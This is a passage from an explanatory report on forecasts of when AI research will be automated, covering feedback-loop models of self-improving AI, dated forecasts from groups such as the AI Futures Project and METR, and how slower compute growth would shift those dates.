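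The model leaves out experiments and training runs, so it probably overstates the chance of an explosion. If research needs experiment compute and α is 0.55, the efficiency return of 1.07 falls to about 0.6. The capability estimate treats length as the only thing that makes a research task hard for AI. But if research judgement improves slowly, it could hold back the loop long after AI can do month-long engineering projects.

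### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the present loop without assuming that AI has taken over. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and multiply three quantities:

- Return to research. Algorithmic efficiency and research input have both grown about threefold a year, which gives a return of 1.
- Response of research to capability. This is the proportional rise in research effort when AI improves by one point.
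- Response of capability to algorithms. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points, which gives a value of 6.5.

The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1, which requires each point to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive over those 16 points, each point raised research effort by about 9%, well below the threshold.

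Several adjustments could change this result. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also leaves out the need for compute. After Greenblatt's formula adjusts for this, the figure falls to a 2.1-fold rise in research effort, or about 5% per point. But recent models have probably helped much more than earlier ones. If all the benefit came from the last eight points, each of those was worth about 10%, or 19% without adjusting for compute.

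The threshold is uncertain too. One estimate collected by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If that is right and research input still grows threefold, the threshold falls to about 7%. But research input may now be growing more than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The loop is probably still too weak to sustain itself, but the data do not show how much stronger it would need to be.

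Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses the model from Cunningham and colleagues to estimate that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Given the 15% threshold, this would mean that AI now raises research effort by only 1.5–3% per point, which compounds to a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 over the 16 points.

METR's estimates for Anthropic provide a rough check. The lower estimate implies a labour uplift of about 2, and the main one about 3.7. By Greenblatt's formula, these raise research effort by factors of about 1.5 and 2.1. If those gains are spread over the same 16 points, the loop is about six times too weak to sustain itself on the lower estimate, in line with Naam, but only about three times too weak on the main one. Anthropic's newer models score higher than Opus 4.8, so the true shortfalls may be somewhat larger.

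Naam argues more broadly that as progress gets harder, maintaining its pace takes exponentially more resources and may require better AI. The growth equation supports this. Laboratories have relied on staff and compute that more than double every year, and they can't keep hiring at that rate for long. When hiring slows, some of AI's contribution will make up for the slower growth in staff rather than speed up progress.

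Naam also argued in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled weakens this point but does not refute it, because Anthropic's compute was growing quickly throughout. The growth equation also predicts a single rise in speed when AI takes over work but the feedback loop is too weak to cause runaway acceleration. Naam accepts that the estimate could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

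Lambert (2026) takes a similar position in *Lossy self-improvement*. He thinks self-improvement is real and does not expect a fast takeoff. He does expect a year or more of rapid progress, because coding assistants make very hard engineering problems approachable.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows how losses inside an organisation can make that difference. Its reproduction number is:

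(share of gains that get through × possible gain in research productivity) ÷ rise in difficulty

Lack of time for review, failure in a full-scale training run, or security rules can keep an improvement out of the next model. Suppose AI's improvements could raise research productivity 1.5 times as fast as research gets harder. If only 60% of those gains reach the next model, the reproduction number falls from 1.5 to 0.9, and the loop damps improvements instead of amplifying them.

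AI systems could reduce these losses by reviewing code and testing one another's results. The industry can also have a stronger loop than any single company, because publications, shared tools and staff who change jobs can carry improvements between companies. If each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own, and improvements passing from each to the other add 0.4, their combined number is 1.1.

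Even if AI accelerates its own research, the acceleration may be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, because AI will help more with some parts of model training than with others. For example, if two processes each use half of a laboratory's training compute and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient, the total compute needed falls by just under half, and further improvement to that process saves almost nothing. The acceleration might also be narrow. AI could get much better at optimising algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and software, without improving as much at other work in the economy.

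### How long each cycle takes

A laboratory often has to train a new model before a discovery can improve the AI systems doing its research, and pretraining can take months. The growth equation omits this delay because it represents progress as continuous.

Forethought argues that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. If better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient, a company could use part of the gain to finish the next run in a third of the time and the rest to train a model with ten times the effective compute. Some improvements, such as better prompts or tools for an existing model, need no pretraining.

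The length of the cycle still limits the speed. In *Recursive Criticality*, the effect of an improvement can multiply by at most the reproduction number each cycle, however much research a laboratory does in parallel. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. Shortening the cycle to three months would raise that limit to about fivefold.

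Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a minimum cycle length also rules out the most extreme forecasts, in which capability becomes infinite by a certain date. Suppose the first cycle takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many cycles then fit into four years, and capability can grow without limit in that time. If no cycle can take less than, say, a month, only a finite number fit into any finite period, so capability can't become infinite. It can still grow faster than exponentially, which Ord considers the normal outcome for a strong loop, so the minimum does little to make an explosion less dramatic in practice.

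### When AI pays for more chips

AI can speed up its own development through revenue as well as software, because better models bring in money for more chips. When Cunningham and colleagues include this route, they count compute growth funded by AI's own success as part of the feedback loop. Progress can then keep accelerating even if software improvements alone are too weak to sustain the acceleration.

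This makes the chips more important than they are in a software explosion, but it also exposes the loop to events outside the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Weak sales or tighter credit could also interrupt the loop.

This loop is also much slower than a software loop because data centres have long lead times. Revenue from a model released today can pay for short-term use of existing chips, but most of the new capacity it finances will arrive in 2028 or later.

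## When forecasters expect AI research to be automated

Most dated forecasts are about when AI will be able to do AI research, not whether the resulting speed-up will sustain itself. Their dates differ by about five years. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that AI would probably be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. Nine months earlier, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa gave a median date of late 2032 for 99% automation.

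The forecasts use several milestones:

- Automated Coder: the leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the best human team without AI.
- 99% automation: AI can do 99% of the tasks in AI research.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI is better than the top human experts at virtually every task, so it could do all white-collar work.

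The table also includes the AI Futures Project's August forecasts, from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), and a commentator's view, from *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Forecast | Milestone | Method | Compute assumption | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Several extrapolations and a simulation | Explicit in the simulation, otherwise through trends | Probably 2027 |
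| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Simulation fitted to coding uplift, revenue and time horizons | Explicit | Medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 |
| Simple uplift extrapolation, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Exponential growth in coding uplift | Through the trend | May 2028 |
| Kwa, February 2026 | 99% automation | Growth model with eight parameters | Explicit | Median of late 2032 |
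| Cotra, November 2026 | Superintelligence | Extrapolation of a compounding speed-up | Through the trend | Within a year, if the speed-up compounds |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Company goal | None stated | March 2028 |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic | Automated AI research | Personal estimate | None stated | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Personal judgement | None stated | Somewhat under 50% for 2027 |

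Both simulations explicitly assume a projected growth path for chips. Neither has a separate term for capacity already on order, so those contracts matter only as evidence for the projected path. Forecasts that extend a trend in AI's abilities or usefulness implicitly assume that chips will keep arriving roughly as they did while the trend formed.

### How METR's figures led to a forecast of 2027

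The AI Futures Project's new date rests more on METR's assessment of Anthropic than on any other evidence. METR's main estimates suggest that AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, which would make the progress multiplier about 1.7. METR's wider range for the speed-up, from 1.3 to 3, would put the multiplier between about 1.2 and 2.6.

The forecasters had not expected anything like 1.7 so soon. In August even the most aggressive of their simulations, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters, gave it a chance of less than 4% by November. They then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

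| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Assume that AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the simulations with a multiplier of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

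The last method uses the AI Futures Model, which simulates many possible futures with different values for its uncertain parameters. Lifland and colleagues discarded every simulation that did not match METR's estimate and looked at when the rest reached the milestone. In these simulations, automation can speed up further progress, an effect that most of the simple extrapolations leave out. When the forecasters also required a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because that multiplier implies that AI's contribution had grown more slowly than in a typical simulation that matched METR's estimate.

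February 2027 also looks too early because, in the median simulation that passed the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, cited in August by Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, offer some support for this. Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers. But models did much worse on Epoch AI's invention test and at designing evaluations for METR.

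The filter also relies on a model that gave less than a 4% chance to an outcome that seems to have happened, so either the measurement is off or something in the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but could not reach a firm conclusion. The simulations that pass the filter have the right multiplier, but they may have it for the wrong reasons, in which case their later dates mean little.

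The simple extrapolations do not have this problem, and most of them still give dates in 2027, but they largely extend short trends from a single company, so they are not independent of one another. All the AI Futures Project's forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Mowshowitz thinks their forecasts have moved in the right direction but a little too far, though he would be surprised if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028.

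### Extrapolating coding uplift

The AI Futures Project previously relied mainly on METR's time horizons to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. This method had a serious weakness, because nobody knows what horizon a model would need to replace a company's engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. Kwa found that changing the parameter for this difference in difficulty could move the predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049.

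In August the forecasters gave most weight to coding uplift instead, meaning the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 is no help at all, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remaining benefit grows exponentially:

uplift after t months = 1 + (uplift now − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here d is the number of months the benefit (the uplift minus 1) takes to double. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a d of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The benefit has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, so these estimates put the Automated Coder in May 2028.

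The doubling time comes partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The benefit, which is the uplift minus 1, therefore grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. Adjusting for Claude Mythos Preview being above Anthropic's long-term trend lengthens this to about 3.5 months. The doubling time is still correct if staff always exaggerate the benefit by the same factor. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of respect for colleagues who thought the growth was slower.

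Exaggeration does affect the starting point, however. METR's later developer trial found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, probably an underestimate, while the staff survey gave about 4. The table applies the same formula to different starting points and doubling times:

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Benefit doubles every 3.5 months | Benefit doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | July 2028 | May 2029 |
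| 2 times | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 times | May 2027 | September 2027 |

The dates cover two years, even though everyone in the table would agree on the method and on what an Automated Coder is.

The full model adds the effects of automation, hiring and compute growth. It takes projections of staff and compute as inputs. Halstead noted in August that these projections dated from the previous December, and that Halstead's own expectations for AI spending had risen since then. The projections are also older than most of the contracts that Anthropic has disclosed.

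Kokotajlo found it striking that uplift, revenue and time horizons all led to much the same date, but he guessed the parameters for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but acknowledge they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa wanted a model that people could understand more easily than the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. Kwa's has eight and took about 15 hours to build and write up. It has two equations:

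growth in S per year = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E/(C × S))^v)

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is how quickly automation rises with effective compute. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and compute, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

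Better software raises f, the share of research tasks that AI can do. People then concentrate on the remaining tasks, so each gets more labour and software improves faster. If AI can do half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much labour. If it can do 99%, each gets 100 times as much. Compute affects progress in two ways, because researchers need it for experiments and because compute multiplied by the level of software (C × S) determines how capable the AI is.

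The parameter v has a large effect on the date. Kwa assumes that at the start of 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. The next table holds that rate constant and uses Kwa's range for 1/v:

| 1/v | Rise in effective compute needed to go from 50% to 99% | Time at 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 1,000 times | 2.7 years |
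| 2.85 (midpoint) | about 490,000 times | 5.1 years |
| 4.2 | about 240 million times | 7.5 years |

In the model itself, the rate changes because automation speeds up software progress, while staff and compute grow more slowly after 2029. Kwa draws the uncertain parameters at random, and the median simulation reaches 99% in mid or late 2032 (the note gives both dates).

Kwa deliberately made three assumptions conservative. Software gains can't reinforce themselves through ever faster growth in time horizons. AI automates a growing share of tasks but never all of them. No task can substitute for another, so the tasks people still do slow the whole process until their share is tiny. The model also leaves out superhuman research taste, which the AI Futures Model treats as a separate source of speed. One assumption, that labour and compute have an elasticity of substitution of 1, favours earlier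 dates. The AI Futures Model treats them as slight complements.

Even so, in most simulations research output rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. That is a strong claim to base on a quick model whose parameters are educated guesses, and Kwa puts little weight on the exact dates. But the model gives a date after 2036 only when both v and β are set to pessimistic values. Raising β to 0.9 alone moves the median only to 2034.

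The assumed 2.6-fold annual growth in compute until 2029 is below the 3.3-fold growth that Epoch AI measured for the world's AI chips. Capacity already on order is probably enough to support the assumed growth for the next year or two.

### Company goals and researchers' opinions

OpenAI has publicly set target dates for automating AI research. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met the first target. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes the company's definition of the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman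 repeated the claim at OpenAI's developer conference later that month, according to Constantin's *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (2026).

OpenAI probably met its goal by that definition, but the definition requires only that the system can do such tasks, not that it usually succeeds. OpenAI's agents complete fewer than half of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and a human intern with that record would need a lot of supervision. The 2028 goal is much harder because the system would presumably have to choose its own research questions. OpenAI has not said how much compute it expects to need.

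Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, a term its chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses for a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make the prediction precise enough to check, and argues that it is unlikely to come true. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, is more cautious and gives automated AI research a 60% chance by the end of 2028. A single probability like this doesn't show what the forecaster assumes about chips, or how much a delay in getting them would change the date.

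Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI gets very good at coding, then takes on parts of research under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles. They disagreed about when this would happen and what would follow, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers.

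The interviews are better evidence about the order of events than about dates. They took place before the models of 2026 existed. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those came through personal contacts and recommendations, so people already interested in the subject were probably overrepresented. Participants discussed compute mainly as something to ration. Ten thought that a company with limited chips might keep its best research models for itself instead of selling access to them. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do the work of researchers paid $1 million.

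### Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence

Ajeya Cotra's forecast is the most dramatic. It starts from Cotra's estimate of a tenfold labour uplift at Anthropic. Better models should speed researchers up further, which would bring still better models sooner. If the speed-up compounds, Cotra writes, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

To illustrate compounding with made-up numbers, suppose that progress now runs at twice its old pace and that the pace doubles every four months. Over the next year, the three four-month periods would bring progress that used to take 8, 16 and 32 months, for a total of 56 months' worth. If the pace stayed at twice the old one, the year would bring only 24 months' worth.

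Cotra calls the extrapolation naive and makes it conditional on compounding. Cotra also considers the tenfold uplift very uncertain, and any compounding would have to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The extrapolation accounts for compute only through its trend, assuming that training compute grows no faster than it did before.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the simulation of a software intelligence explosion, treats METR's work as strong evidence that full automation is closer, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. A doubled pace is evidence against the view that extra labour is almost useless without more compute, but it does not test the milder view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that a shortage of compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He is less confident of an intelligence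 explosion than the AI Futures Project seems to be.

### Why the dates are five years apart

Part of the gap arises because the milestones measure different things. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when AI working alone does better than people working alone. AI could meet that standard and still do research faster with some human help, for instance if it ran a hundred times as many experiments but chose them slightly worse. Kwa's milestone of 99% automation measures how much of the work still needs people, so it could come later.

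Forecasters also give different weight to the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which METR had not yet assessed when Kwa built the model. With starting values from the middle of Kwa's ranges, the model predicts that AI will be able to do about 56% of research tasks in November 2026, a labour uplift of 2.3. If software provides two thirds of progress, a progress multiplier of 1.7 requires a labour uplift of nearly 8 in the model, even with the highest weight Kwa allows for labour. If the multiplier were already that high, AI would be doing about 87% of the tasks, and the model's forecast would be almost two years too late.

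METR's lower estimate, which came from fitting the index to models from all developers, gives a very different result. A multiplier of 1.3 requires an uplift of about 2.9, which puts automation at 65% and the model only about five months behind. Choosing between two ways of analysing METR's public data therefore changes the result by about a year and a half in Kwa's model.

Forecasts depend just as much on assumptions about the last few tasks. In Kwa's model, the automated share approaches 100% but never reaches it. The AI Futures Model uses a similar curve for coding, but by default the curve levels off at 105%, so AI can eventually do all coding tasks. With the midpoint value of v and effective compute growing 13-fold a year, a curve that levels off at 105% passes 100% nearly two years before Kwa's curve reaches 99%.

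It is hard to say which assumption is better, because the remaining tasks may differ in kind from those AI already does. Cotra (2026) argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that long software projects may be easier than their length suggests. A year-long project is often a collection of tasks that take a few weeks each, so agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size by dividing up the work. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. The argument also fits software better than research, where the result of one experiment often determines the next one.

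### How earlier forecasts have done

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes AI companies going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its authors did not all expect events to move that fast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median forecast had already slipped to 2028 and some of the others' medians were in the early 2030s, which made the scenario roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome. Lifland says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely single years.

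AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* includes compute in its definition of one milestone, the superhuman coder. A company reaches it when it could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has researchers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A company with too few chips could not reach this milestone, however good its models were.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions with what had happened. They found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and later revised that figure to about 75%. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

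In 2025, compute grew roughly as the scenario had assumed, but AI sped up research far less than expected. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, uplift was only 17% of what they had predicted, and that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction.

Cotra's much older forecasting model had a similar error. Cotra in effect predicted the data-centre boom, coming close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computation would become, but assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year. The real figure was nearer 200%. Forecasters have predicted chips fairly well, but they have been much worse at predicting what human or AI researchers would do with them.

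By November 2026, uplift was ahead of the scenario, reversing the February result. Lifland and colleagues calculate that November's progress multiplier of 1.7 is five months early, since the scenario reaches that level around April 2027. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the multiplier would have reached 1.7 around December 2027. Uplift may have overtaken every other measure in a few months. But some of the reversal may come from a change of method, because the February grade used the forecasters' own estimates of uplift, while the November figure comes from METR's study of one company.

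Many forecasters underestimated AI progress in 2026. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* argued that full automation of AI research before 2028 would mostly require a breakthrough large enough to depart from the existing trend. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for METR's longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous model. By March, Cotra considered the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours.

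Cotra may have raised the forecast too far. In November, Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, much closer to Cotra's earlier forecast than to the revised one. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Cotra, because METR had moved to harder tasks by then and companies may have better unreleased models. Still, the 12-hour estimate was a weak basis for quadrupling a forecast, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

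Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved in both directions:

| When he made the forecast | Milestone | His view |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | Median of 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Median of 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Median of late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of November 2027 |
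| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |

The December 2025 change came from a new forecasting model, which put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, partly because it assumed less help from AI before then. The April 2026 change had several causes, including faster growth in time horizons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) also reports that he was so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one.

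Lifland's view changed even faster. In August his median for the Automated Coder was January 2030, with a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. Less than three months later he thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is at least as hard to build, would probably arrive in 2027. One assessment of one company moved his date by more than two years, so another could move it back by as much. Still, it is reasonable to revise a forecast in response to important evidence, and these forecasters publish their revisions more openly than most.

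## How far the dates move if compute growth slows

Without the chips AI companies have on order, AI research might still be automated soon, or it might take decades longer. That depends on how much of the research AI takes over before the supply of chips stops growing. Forecasting models that include compute can be used to get a rough estimate of the delay, by changing the assumed supply of chips and seeing how far the dates move.

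### A model that ties time horizons to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two trends. Between 2019 and 2025, METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's compute for research and training also grew at a steady rate. Their model connects the two in three steps:

1. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute. A 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.45%.
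2. Better algorithms come from experiments, and they get harder to find. Algorithms therefore improve at a steady rate only if experiment compute keeps growing.
3. Training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate, so a slowdown affects both.

Together these give:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute

Here γ is the 0.45 from the first step, and r is the returns to software research. If compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, its logarithmic growth rate halves, so the time horizon takes 14 months to double instead of seven.

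The second step assumes that experiments, not researchers, limit progress, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Their figures also imply that if compute stopped growing and staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, horizons would double only about every five years.

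Whitfill and colleagues tested the first step on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, though the gains shrank slightly for the largest models. They do not consider this evidence decisive, since it comes from only two families.

For their slowdown scenario, they used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth stays near its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. They compared the results with a continuation of the old trend:

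| Time horizon | Success rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | about 2 years |
| One month | 50% | about 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One month | 80% | 7 years |

Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If the shrinking gains in the largest models are real, the delay for a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven.

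### What the faster progress of 2026 changes

These delays are now out of date. If horizons at 50% reliability keep doubling every 3.6 months from METR's latest figure of 27 hours, they will reach a month of work (about 167 hours) around September 2027. The slowdown in the scenario would not have begun by then, so it would no longer cause the four-year delay.

The delay for 80% reliability shrinks too. Today's horizon at that success rate might be anywhere from about two to seven hours. If compute growth halved in January 2028 and horizon growth halved with it, a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would come three to eleven months late, instead of seven years late.

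This calculation assumes that horizons still grow in proportion to compute, but their recent acceleration makes that doubtful. At the old pace of horizon growth, the model implied that algorithms were improving about 3.5-fold a year. At the new pace, with compute growing no faster, it implies about 40-fold a year, well above even the tenfold estimate that Cunningham and colleagues collected. Some other change must have made horizons grow faster.

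The forum post *METR Time Horizons* suggests that reinforcement learning caused the recent faster progress in AI. Companies could expand reinforcement learning very quickly at first because it used only a small part of their training compute. Once it uses a large part, it can grow only as fast as the total. The post therefore predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November measurements show no slowdown yet. If the post is right, the pace of progress will soon depend on new chips again, but if AI's help with research is now the main cause of the faster progress, a shortage of chips may matter less than the 2025 model implies.

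### Three futures for compute

Thomas Kwa's timeline model for METR takes the growth of compute as an input, so it can show what happens when that growth changes. The table below sets every uncertain parameter to the middle of Kwa's range and compares three cases:

- **Growth on trend.** Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, as Kwa assumes. Growth then drops to twofold a year and slows gradually to 1.25-fold by 2058.
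- **Only committed capacity arrives.** Compute grows 2.6-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028, then stops growing. This is a rough guess at what existing contracts will deliver.
- **Growth stops now.** Compute stays at its January 2027 level.

Human staff double every year until 2029 in all three cases and grow by 10% a year after that.

| Share of research tasks AI can do | Growth on trend | Only committed capacity | Growth stops now |
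|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | November 2027 | November 2027 | mid-2029 |
| 90% | early 2029 | spring 2030 | about 2043 |
| 99% | early 2033 | about 2100 | after 2100 |

In this model, committed capacity brings 90% automation forward by about 13 years compared with no further compute growth. But it is not enough for 99% automation, which needs more chips, most of which companies have not yet ordered.

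The dates around 2100 are not serious forecasts. They arise because Kwa's model gives compute about three times as much weight as labour and always requires people to do some of the work, however good AI becomes. If compute growth stops now, using Ryan Greenblatt's higher labour weight of 0.55 moves 99% automation to about 2075, which is still very late.

Kwa's starting point may also be too low. If METR's main estimate for Anthropic is right, the model implies that AI could already do about 87% of research tasks. With that starting point, AI reaches 95% in the model in about 2031, even if compute stops growing in January 2027.

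A gradual slowdown delays the dates much less than a halt. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in training compute and staff, the period shifted to mid-2028 to mid-2030, a delay of a year or less. Their model includes stronger software feedback than Kwa's, so AI can make up for more of the missing chips.

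Partial self-improvement would continue without the committed compute, since AI systems already do much of the engineering on existing chips. Full self-improvement would probably come much later if compute stopped growing before AI could do nearly all the research. Davidson and Houlden's simulation with a fixed number of chips suggests that a halt after that point would matter less.

### Whether the next few years are unusually likely

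Compute is growing much faster than it can for long. Some people conclude that AI research will probably be automated either in the next few years or much later. *METR Time Horizons* reports that some people inside AI companies have held this view. It relies on four premises:

1. AI progress depends largely on the growth of compute.
2. Money, power and chip supply can't support the present growth for more than a few years.
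3. The compute that arrives before then has a substantial chance of being enough.
4. Nothing else will replace compute as a source of rapid progress.

Suppose a forecaster thinks each tenfold increase in compute has a 10% chance of bringing automation. When compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's AI chips have recently, a tenfold increase takes just under two years, so the chance is about 5% a year. If growth slows to 1.25-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes ten years and the chance falls to about 1% a year.

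The second premise is hard to dispute. If annual spending by the four largest buyers kept growing at its recent rate of 84%, it would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of current US GDP. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that larger projects take longer to build. Investors unsure of their returns will also want to see how one generation of products sells before funding the next.

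But compute growth may slow less than the argument assumes, because AI's revenue can pay for more chips. If AI systems start doing a large share of the economy's work, investing a few trillion dollars a year might be reasonable. Even with that money, new power lines and chip factories take time to build, so revenue can more easily prolong fast growth than remove the limit on it.

Older chips also keep working, so total compute can grow even when purchases do not. With 3.3-fold annual growth, about 70% of the chips in use at the end of a year are new. If companies then bought the same amount of computing power every year, the total would still rise by 70% in the first year, 41% in the second and 29% in the third. These figures assume that nobody retires any chips. Where electricity is scarce, companies may replace old chips with more efficient ones, which would slow this growth.

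The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Horizons grew about twice as fast in 2024 and 2025 as before, although the growth rate of compute did not double, which suggests that companies can find other sources of progress. But Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms have historically depended on growing compute, so software progress might also slow if compute growth does. Software progress could still compensate for slower compute growth if AI systems replaced enough human research labour, or if researchers found another method as productive as reinforcement learning.

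The argument is a good reason to think automation is more likely in any one of the next few years than in a typical year of the 2040s, but a much weaker reason to expect a long wait if automation has not come by 2030. Kwa's forecast already assumes slower growth in compute and staff from 2029, and its median date is still late 2032. Unless people deliberately slowed AI, a much longer wait would require what Kwa calls a wall, in which compute and staff growth slow around 2030, no new model design brings a breakthrough, and companies find nothing else worth spending more on.

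### Why a six-week delay moves the dates by days

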